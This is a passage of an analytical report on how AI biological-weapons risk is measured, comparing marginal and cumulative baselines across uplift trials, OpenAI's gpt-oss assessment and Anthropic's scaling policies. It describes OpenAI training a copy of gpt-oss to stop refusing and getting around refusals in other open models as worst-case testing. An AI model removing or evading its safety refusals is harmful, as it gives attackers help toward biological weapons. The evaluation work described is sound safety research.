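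SecureBio's dashboard includes a partial remedy, an index that combines many tests using the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so harder tests can still distinguish between models that score near the maximum on easier ones. But it cannot correct for contamination, which occurs when a model's training data resemble the test questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that contamination can inflate scores. Some of the 35 points could reflect better recall of similar questions rather than greater ability.

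### What the scores imply about risk

SecureBio says the VCT does not measure danger as such. The test covers standard techniques that researchers use every day. SecureBio also concedes that a person needs some expertise to ask such detailed questions, but argues that a beginner can learn enough to do so from manuals and the models themselves.

Beginners using a model achieve much less than the model can alone. According to the Hindustan Times article, novices using AI averaged 28% on the VCT, which is above the virologists' average but only about half of what the newest models score by themselves, though the novices may have used older models. According to a METR post (2026), o3's results did not establish whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work otherwise beyond them. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI did not significantly increase the number of participants who finished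 the central tasks.

The most thorough sceptical case, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), predates that trial. It reviewed the published evidence and concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concern. The organisers of an early classroom exercise had said that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they had never checked what the students could have found on the internet. The RAND and OpenAI trials made that comparison and found no significant uplift, while Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without enough detail to judge it. Peppin and colleagues also criticised the theory because gathering information is only an early stage of an attack. They recommended studying the whole chain of steps instead of testing models' biological knowledge alone.

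The criticism of the early evidence is sound, but null results from such small trials don't establish that the risk was low. The argument about the chain is stronger but needs some care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker without AI has an 80% chance of finding the necessary information and a 5% chance of carrying out the laboratory work, which gives a 4% chance of doing both. A model that makes the information certain raises this to 5%, and no later model can raise it further through information alone. If AI also doubles the chance of success in the laboratory, it rises to 10%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a model's written advice can improve laboratory work.

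In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security. Many assume that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and struggle to put into words, and Brent and McKelvey also consider the benchmarks inadequate. They draw on the case of a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses for an explosive, and on past efforts to document laboratory procedures, to identify elements of technical success that a model can describe in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 and reported that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus.

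Two of those models, GPT-4o and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have the lowest scores in the table above. If Brent and McKelvey are right, a model that scored 19% could already give dangerous help, and much of AI's contribution may have come before most of the 35-point increase. The later increases would then matter less than they appear to, and the cumulative contribution would be larger than the low early score suggested.

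But Brent and McKelvey's evidence consists of historical cases and conversations with models, with no comparison between people who had AI and people who did not. Specialists may also get better answers than novices do, because they know what to ask and can recognise a mistake. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later examined the participants' conversations from Hong and colleagues' trial. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, the models often gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of tacit, hands-on knowledge was not the only reason the novices failed. This supports part of Brent and McKelvey's argument but casts doubt on their claim that models could already guide ordinary users reliably, though newer models may well give better advice.

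If higher scores make no difference in the laboratory, both the risk added by each new model and AI's total contribution to risk would be small, at least for attacks that depend on laboratory work.

Equal increases in score also don't necessarily mean equal increases in risk. Suppose a procedure involves 20 decisions, any one of which can ruin it. Someone who follows a model that is right 76% of the time would succeed in 0.4% of attempts. At 90% they would succeed in 12%, and at 95% in 36%. With six statements per question, as in the earlier example, the corresponding test scores would be about 19%, 53% and 74%. The first 34-point gain in score would therefore raise the chance of success by about 12 percentage points, and the next 21-point gain would raise it by about 24. Real laboratory workers can notice and correct some errors, so the chance of success probably rises less steeply than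 this, but small gains late in a series of models could still matter more than large ones at the start.

The trial by Hong and colleagues provides one rough point on this curve. Its estimate of a 40% gain for novices is uncertain and came from models that scored up to about 44% on the VCT. The best score has since risen by 10 percentage points. Measuring how much that increase helps novices would take another laboratory trial with the newer models.

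## Open-weight releases judged against models already available

Every model that set a record on the VCT was closed. A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, so it must estimate beforehand how much the model would help an attacker. Marginal accounting suits this decision in one respect, because existing open-weight models will remain available whatever the developer decides.

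### A framework for open models

Kapoor and colleagues thought that researchers disagreed about open models partly because they had studied different parts of the question. In 2024 they proposed six steps for assessing any one kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
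3. Describe the defences that already exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, meaning what open models add in view of that risk and those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The second and third steps take existing technology as the baseline. In biology, for example, an open model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but people can also find such information on the internet. The model's answers alone therefore don't show that it has made an attack more likely.

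Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies against these steps, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The biosecurity study lacked four of the six steps, including the existing risk and the evidence of marginal risk. They added that an incomplete study could still be right, but did not by itself show that open models had increased the risk. But when they applied the framework to altered sexual images of people who had not consented, they found that open models had added considerable risk.

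They also allow other baselines, including hypothetical ones. For example, a developer could compare publishing the weights with offering the same model only through its own servers. The developer would then have to examine how well the closed version's safeguards work, instead of assuming that a closed release is safe.

The framework is ambiguous about which baseline to use, and this has become more important since 2024. The second step describes a world without any open models, while the fourth starts from the status quo, which includes all the open models already released. A developer using the second step's baseline estimates what open models have added as a group, while one using the fourth step's baseline estimates only what the newest model adds to the rest. The gap between the two estimates can grow with every release. Both baselines also include closed models, so neither gives AI's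 total contribution, and none of the six steps involves adding up the results of successive assessments.

The US government took a similar approach in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) in response to an executive order. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency considered the risks specific to open weights rather than the general risks of AI, and concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of such weights. The Benton Institute's summary under the same title lists the agency's recommendations, which include measuring how long open models take to match the leading closed ones, developing benchmarks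 for monitoring, and restricting access later if the evidence calls for it.

This approach leaves out any risk that open and closed models have in common. If closed models become more dangerous and open models follow a few months later, the difference between them might not change. Measuring that lag would at least show the government how long it has to prepare after a closed model acquires a dangerous ability.

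The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also considers the marginal risk of open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a substantial total even if each one looks acceptable. Developers could guard against this by agreeing beforehand how much total risk is tolerable and checking each release against what remains. But the 2025 edition notes that companies often set their own risk tolerance. Separate limits would not cap the total, because each company could use up its own allowance.

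Two years after the framework appeared, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) said it was still unclear how much risk open-weight models would pose compared with closed ones. Tse and colleagues add that most evaluations don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models.

### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

OpenAI compared its models with existing open models in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since 2019. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions about biology. The first was whether attackers could modify the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" threshold, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. This question used a fixed-year baseline, because OpenAI's policy measured that help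 against the tools of 2021. The second question, which used a post-AI baseline, was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI imitated a skilled attacker with a large budget. OpenAI trained a private copy of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible on biology. It then compared this worst-case version with a non-refusing version of o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI also had scores from human experts on the same tests.

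| Test | Expert score | Worst-case gpt-oss against the experts | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower | No clear difference |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% (80th percentile) | Higher | About the same | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | Lower | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
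| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% (80th percentile) | Lower | Lower | Higher |

The paper and the model card used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and their results differ on the second test. The worst-case model scored one point higher than o3 in Wallace and colleagues' paper, but o3 ranked first in the model card. SecureBio ran four more tests, including the VCT. On average, the worst-case model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, even when R1 could browse the web.

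The comparison with o3 bears on the first question because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model that did no better would presumably be below High too. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and agreed that gpt-oss did not reach the threshold even after the extra training. This reasoning depends on the quality of the tests, and gpt-oss may not have been far below the threshold. Less than three weeks before the release, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology.

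OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to judge whether releasing it would advance the frontier. On most tests, at least one of them already came close to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new capability but would not advance the frontier significantly. They gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could do so little once the weights were public.

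This conclusion is safer because Wallace and colleagues gave the extra training only to gpt-oss. The same training would probably have improved the other open-weight models too, so the comparison likely exaggerates what gpt-oss added. However, they compared only test scores, and they acknowledge that models might also differ in how easy they are to run or modify. According to the model card, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80 GB graphics chip, and gpt-oss-20b runs on systems with as little as 16 GB of memory. If another model with similar scores needs much more computing power, gpt-oss could offer the same help to many more people, and the scores would not show it.

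OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. In response, it added a test of laboratory errors that models could not have seen in training. This appears to be the last test in the table, the only one of the four on which gpt-oss clearly beat all the other open-weight models. Without the outside review, the release might have seemed to add even less to what open-weight models could already do.

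The baseline also changed while OpenAI was still testing. At first, the main comparison was with DeepSeek R1, which SecureBio regarded as the most capable open-weight model available. OpenAI then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which Epoch AI lists as released on 11 July and 25 July. The model card relies on these two models for its finding that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had released the same model in June, its lead over DeepSeek R1 might have counted as a modest advance, even though its capabilities, and what an attacker could do with them, would have been the same.

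### The same scores against a pre-AI baseline

The natural pre-AI comparison for gpt-oss would be novices with only a search engine, but OpenAI's human scores came from experts with doctorates. Novices would presumably do worse than most experts, so on tests where gpt-oss beats the experts, it offers novices something they didn't have before AI.

On the test of tacit knowledge, only about a fifth of the experts scored above 63%. The worst-case gpt-oss also scored above 63%, but Kimi K2 did about equally well, so gpt-oss added almost nothing by comparison. If a novice with a search engine would have scored, hypothetically, 40%, then gpt-oss was at least 23 points better than the novice. A developer who reported only the comparison with Kimi K2 would be correct about this release, but readers would not learn how far open models as a group had risen above the pre-AI baseline.

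The long-form questions about biological threats give a similar result. The experts scored about 20%. The worst-case model scored higher, but its score was too close to those of the other open-weight models to tell them apart. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI released scored zero because it refused to answer, so someone who can't remove the safeguards would get no help from it with these questions. They might do better with another open-weight model, though OpenAI had to get around refusals in those as well.

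On the two tests of laboratory errors, gpt-oss scored below the experts. These scores are less informative about how it compares with a novice, because it might still have done much better than one.

The benefit in the laboratory may have been much smaller than these gains in test scores suggest. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial could use OpenAI's best models of the time, and the estimated benefit was modest. Since gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall, it probably would not have helped those novices any more. Open models' contribution to laboratory work, measured from a pre-AI baseline, may therefore also have been modest.

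OpenAI's first question was whether the model had crossed a fixed line, regardless of how many other models had already crossed it. Of the two questions, only this one could have revealed a large cumulative contribution. Wallace and colleagues explain that developers need both questions because, if they looked only at the difference from existing models, a series of open releases could gradually reach High without any one of them being a clear step forward.

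For gpt-oss, both answers favoured release. The decision will be harder when they conflict because a new open model has reached High but similar models are already public. Withholding it might do little to protect anyone, but releasing it would mean that the threshold no longer limited anything. OpenAI's policy has a separate clause for when another developer has already released a High-capability system.

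### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

In 2026, Reflection AI made the same kind of comparison between Beam and Kimi K3, including a small trial that found no material uplift from either model. Kimi K2, a predecessor of Kimi K3, had been part of the baseline for gpt-oss a year earlier. Reflection's results don't show how far open models have come since 2025, because that would require giving the older models the same tests.

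The record for general capability is much more complete. Epoch AI publishes each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an uncertainty range. The table starts with the version of DeepSeek R1 that OpenAI used as a baseline, then lists a selection of leading open-weight models.

| Open-weight model | Date | Index score | Range of uncertainty | Points above the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
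| DeepSeek R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 | – |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 | 3.4 |

The score rose by 9.4 points in about eleven months, and no step was larger than 3.6. The total increase is larger than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts at about 8 points. Each model's range overlaps heavily with the next one's, so comparing each release only with the one before might never have shown a clear improvement. The first and last models' ranges come close but do not overlap. Checking for overlap is a crude test, but it shows the same pattern as the small uplift trials, where the total change can be detectable even when no single step is. On this scale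 gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, below DeepSeek R1, so adding it to the table would not change the total.

These scores measure general capability, and the lag in biology could be different. Some developers remove biological material from the training data, which could hold a model back in biology alone. In the one direct comparison, the lag in biology was short. The worst-case version of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and gpt-oss was released less than four months after o3.

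How far open models trail closed ones depends on how one measures the lag. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available and measured how long ago the best closed model had last been statistically indistinguishable from it. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The average rises to six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with.

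Kimi K2.6 shows why the two answers differ. It scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly above GPT-5's 150.0 from August 2025 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. By the scores alone, a closed model had been ahead for at least five months. But the uncertainty ranges of Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap a good deal, so a statistical test might not find a difference between them.

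Epoch AI expects its figures to understate the true lag, if anything. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers concentrate more on the public ones, and the leading companies with closed models don't always release their best models. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models for these tests may run them less well than they could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the lag only as less than a year.

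The lag can be used to estimate roughly when a capability found in a closed model will become part of the open-weight baseline. OpenAI first treated a system as High in biology in July 2025. If open models trailed by four to six months in biology too, an open model with similar abilities would have appeared between November 2025 and January 2026. Doubling the lag to allow for the weakness of public benchmarks gives a range of March to July 2026. All of these dates have passed, so the conflict between OpenAI's two questions may no longer be hypothetical. However, this is only an extrapolation from general capability, and Reflection's results for Kimi K3 give a weak reason to doubt it.

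Comparing open models with closed ones also does little to limit open models' capabilities when the lag between them is steady. Suppose developers may publish any model that is no more capable than the best closed one. Open models that are always four months behind would pass every time, but their capabilities would grow as fast as those of closed models. By the end of each year, anyone could download models about as good as the best closed ones from that August.

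### How each release changes the next comparison

Let G be the highest level of ability among the open-weight models that people can already download, and let c be the level of a new one. The release raises the highest level by

max(0, c − G),

and the baseline for the next release becomes max(G, c). This number can rise or stay the same, but it can never fall, because nobody can remove the earlier models. Once OpenAI had published gpt-oss, the next developer could match its score on unpublished laboratory procedures and truthfully report no advance on that test.

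Different models are good at different things, so a single score for ability can hide what a new model adds. OpenAI found that no open model was consistently better than the rest at biology. Suppose that one model scores 60 on planning and 30 on troubleshooting, and a new one scores 30 and 60. An attacker who uses both can get 60 on each task, but comparing the models' averages, which are equal, would miss this improvement. A developer that wants to know what its model adds should therefore compare it, task by task, with the best open model for that task. By this standard, gpt-oss advanced the frontier on one of the four tests in OpenAI's table, though nobody knows how much that matters for a real attack.

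According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can keep many casual users from getting an open model by taking it down, though a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. The model's developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, whereas the developer of a closed model can change the version everybody uses. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they train it further.

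The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that leaving harmful material out of the training data can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as adding defences afterwards. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss and also roughly halved several biology-related datasets. The halving seems to have made little difference, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. Wallace and colleagues caution that an attacker might recover some dangerous knowledge by training the model on the filtered-out documents.

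The distinction between open and closed models also depends on security, because a closed model's weights, if stolen, could be just as impossible to recover as openly released ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind as of December 2025.

Even an accurate assessment at release can become out of date. Tse and colleagues argue that it does not settle how much harm an open model will cause later, partly because other people's further training can weaken its protections. To see what this does to the accounts, let B(k) be the yearly risk just before release k and A(k) the risk just after it, with everything unrelated to AI unchanged. The total increase over n releases is then

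[A(1) − B(1)] + … + [A(n) − B(n)] + [B(2) − A(1)] + … + [B(n) − A(n−1)].

The terms up to A(n) − B(n) are the increases that developers can try to measure when they release their models. The remaining terms are the increases between releases, as people find better ways to modify and combine existing models. A developer that compares its new model with the world just before its release counts those increases as part of the baseline, so no developer's figures include them. Testing a worst-case version of the model, as OpenAI did, captures some of them in the release assessment, but only to the extent that the developer can anticipate what others will do. Tse and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which changes should prompt a new evaluation. This would record more of the later increases but would not reverse them.

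Mistakes disappear from the accounts in the same way. Suppose a developer estimates that its open model will add 2 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, and the true figure is 5. The next developer compares its model with a world that already includes all 5. Even if every later assessment is accurate, the reported increases will add up to 3 in 10,000 less than the real total.

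## Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

One way to keep counting earlier increases in risk is to use a fixed baseline. Anthropic has tried this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, which went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Over that time, Anthropic mostly kept other companies' newest models out of its baseline for biological risk, but its commitments to address that risk increasingly depended on those models.

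| Version | Baseline for biological weapons | Effect of a competitor's weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Search engines, textbooks and similar sources, without other advanced AI | None on the safety level a model needs |
| 2.0 (October 2024) and 2.2 (May 2025) | Online resources of 2023 | Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No year named | Anthropic promises only what it would do regardless of other companies |
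| 3.4 (July 2026) | The best AI models of 2023, for novel weapons only | The same as in version 3.0 |

### Leaving out other companies' models

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. One way for a model to reach ASL-3 was to substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with the risk when people had only sources such as search engines and textbooks. Anthropic promised to pause development if its models improved faster than it could put the required safeguards in place.

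A footnote specified that Anthropic would measure risk relative to a baseline "excluding other advanced AI systems". Anthropic could move a model down a level if defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find, but not if the information was easier to find because of other companies' language models. It said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom", since a catastrophic risk from other models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one.

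This is very close to the ideal cumulative baseline, today's world with AI removed. The footnote also closed a gap in Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk, which covered large-scale harm that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Suppose an attacker could get the same help from either of two companies' models. Each company could then claim that its own model made no difference, because the attacker could have used the other one. Neither can claim this if the baseline excludes the other company's model.

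Anthropic placed Claude 2, its leading model in 2023, at ASL-2, and thought its competitors' models probably belonged there too. These models sometimes gave information about catastrophic misuse that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to pose a significant risk. Anthropic saw a real chance that the next generation of models would reach ASL-3.

### The 2023 baseline and its exception

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, introduced a fixed-year baseline. A model would cross the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would compare what such people could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using "2023-level online resources". It would assume they had funding and up to a year,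 but no initial specialised expertise.

Anthropic conceded that this comparison is hard to make in practice. It said the purpose was to measure risk "relative to the world in 2023" and so find out how much risk the current generations of frontier models were creating. This measure is cumulative because it covers several generations of models, not just the newest one.

None of the trials described earlier makes exactly this comparison. Their participants had between a few hours and eight weeks, not a year, and the control groups used the internet of the time. With a year, people might get much more out of a model, or they might manage without one, so the trials could overstate or understate the uplift the threshold concerns.

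Anthropic used a different baseline for its ASL-3 safeguards. To show that they worked, it had to demonstrate that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". Anthropic did not specify a year for this comparison or say whether those tools included other companies' models. If they did, the test would become easier to pass as those models improved, even though the threshold stayed tied to 2023.

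Under another footnote, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The stated reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did lower them, Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

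Under this exception, Anthropic would use the cumulative figure to describe the danger and the marginal figure to choose its safeguards. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the footnote in version 1.0, under which another company's dangerous model was no excuse. Anthropic also set no limit on the overall risk while the exception applied.

### How small steps added up to a full assessment

Version 2.0 also contained a rule for deciding which models needed thorough testing. Anthropic would first check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

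1. The model's performance on automated tests in risky areas had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would produce. Effective compute is a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms.
2. Six months' worth of further training and other techniques for getting more out of a model had accumulated since the last assessment.

The senior employee responsible for the policy could also order an assessment at any time. If neither condition applied and nobody ordered one, no further testing was necessary.

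The rule catches gradual progress because it compares each new model with the last one Anthropic fully assessed, not the last one it released. If each model had 1.5 times the effective compute of its predecessor, comparing only successive models would never show a fourfold increase. Measured from the last full assessment, the increases are 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1, so the fourth model triggers a new assessment. The six-month condition covers even slower progress, as well as improvements in how people use a model that Anthropic has already released.

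After each full assessment, the count restarts from the newly assessed model. Anthropic used the difference between its own models only to decide when to run a full assessment. The assessment itself compared the model with the resources of 2023, so it included everything the earlier models had added. An assessment that measured only the change since the previous one would have lost track of those earlier increases.

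Anthropic also had to judge whether a model was likely to reach a threshold once outsiders had improved it with widely accessible techniques, and to forecast informally how much test results would rise before the next assessment. These requirements covered some of the increases between releases that an assessment on the release date would miss, but not what other developers' models added, because only Anthropic's own models could trigger an assessment.

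Version 1.0 had required evaluations every three months. Anthropic lengthened the interval because teams were running frequent evaluations instead of improving them.

### Claude Opus 4 and the difficulty of proving either case

The threshold led to stronger safeguards in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which had taken effect that month, kept the comparison with 2023 for novices in a threshold now called CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A higher threshold, CBRN-4, concerned state programmes. A model would cross it by enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed weapons team. Anthropic named no baseline year for CBRN-4.

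Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the CBRN-3 threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. The decision on Opus 4 followed this rule and was not a finding that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's trial of Opus 4 suited the rule fairly well because the control group had no AI, although its members were working in 2025 rather than 2023. Opus 4's measured advantage over Claude Sonnet 4 was much smaller than its advantage over the control group, so a rule based on what Opus 4 added to existing models would have made stronger safeguards harder to justify.

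The evidence was still unclear nine months later, when Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 and described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company had also supported a large laboratory trial and found the results ambiguous, especially because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

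### Version 3.0 and the collective action problem

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) split its safeguards into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low, and Anthropic does not commit to doing these things on its own.

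Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which no single developer can secure a result that depends on all of them. In earlier versions, it had promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It now wrote that, for society, "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

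Ecosystem-wide risk is an absolute quantity that includes everything AI has added, but Anthropic used it to support a marginal argument that a pause by one company would change little. That argument depends on how competitors would respond, which is much harder to measure than a model's capabilities. Because the argument concerns what a company should promise, a company could accept it and still measure its models against a world without AI.

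In biology, the distinction between the two lists matters most for novel weapons. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the industry-wide standard as well. For novel weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, and it will advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. The industry-wide standard for novel weapons is higher, since even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic does not say that it expects to meet this standard.

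### The return of 2023

Version 3.0 set no baseline year for either biological threshold. A model crossed a threshold if it could "significantly help" certain people to create and use a weapon, but Anthropic did not say what help those people would have had without the model.

According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company revised its threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3, in May 2026. A model now crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote again uses 2023 as a reference point, explaining "otherwise" with the example of "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

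Without a fixed baseline year, this threshold could eventually become impossible to cross. If a competitor's model could already replace the specialist, a team would not need to recruit one even without Anthropic's model, so Anthropic could say that its own model replaced nobody. With the baseline fixed at 2023, any model that can replace the specialist crosses the threshold, even if another model could do so first.

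This baseline includes the best models of 2023, so comparisons against it leave out whatever those models had already contributed to biological risk. That contribution was probably small, since Anthropic judged in 2023 that Claude 2 and similar models did not yet pose significant risks, and the small RAND and OpenAI trials of models from that year found no significant uplift.

The fixed year has therefore moved from the threshold for novices in version 2.0 to the threshold for well-resourced teams in version 3.4. The threshold for known weapons still has no fixed year, which leaves the comparison unclear for the danger that most of the uplift trials have studied.

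The revision also lowered the required severity of harm, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 in version 3.0 to consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse in version 3.4. But the newer definition requires the model to replace an expert rather than only help a team, so a model that crosses the threshold in one version might not cross it in the other.

### How Anthropic promises to report the total

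Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has had to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. For each threat, it must analyse the "remaining absolute risk", meaning the risk left after its safeguards. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk other developers' models already pose.

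If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies continuing partly by pointing to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", it must also explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how that comparison affected its assessment, what benefits come from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

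These rules make a marginal argument more visible and harder to use than the exception in version 2.0 did. They still don't limit total risk, and Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high enough for them to apply. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the policy requires only an analysis and an overall assessment, not a number. Even a careful report might therefore contain no figure that a regulator could combine with other companies' results.

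Risk Reports also replaced the rule about fourfold increases. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to publish a separate discussion if it released a model significantly more capable than any in its latest Risk Report. Under version 3.4, Anthropic compares the new model with all models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Small increases in capability should still accumulate, because a model that Anthropic has not analysed does not become part of the comparison.

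But "significantly more capable" has no numerical threshold, and a brief analysis in a system card might be enough to move the point of comparison forward. The statements about Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reported in *BioTIER* show how this could happen, because each compares a model only with its predecessor and doesn't show the total change since 2023. The regular Risk Reports limit this problem because they have to cover absolute risk even when each new model is only slightly better than the last.

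An appendix sets out when Anthropic would delay its work because of its competitors' positions. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

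However, "highly capable" refers to a threshold for automating AI research, so a model that could help design a novel biological weapon would not trigger either commitment unless it also crossed that threshold. Anthropic does promise a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, but this effort need not include a delay. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

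### Karnofsky's defence and a critic's reply

The fullest defence of version 3.0 is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023 and led the rewriting at Anthropic, though he gives only his own views. He says he never thought a careful company should slow down when others would not. METR's original proposal let a developer continue if competitors posed unacceptable risks, provided the developer admitted that its own development was no longer safe. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment.

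His main argument concerns the long period in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. His example is the uncertainty about biological risk that followed the Opus 4 decision. He expects that if Anthropic had to pause at the start of such a period, it would look alarmist and some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity.

Karnofsky also argues that strict consequences distort measurement. In his view, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds under the old policy would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, because there was no plausible way to build the required protections in time. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. He expects it to be easier to be honest in a Risk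 Report, which describes the risk without automatically requiring a pause.

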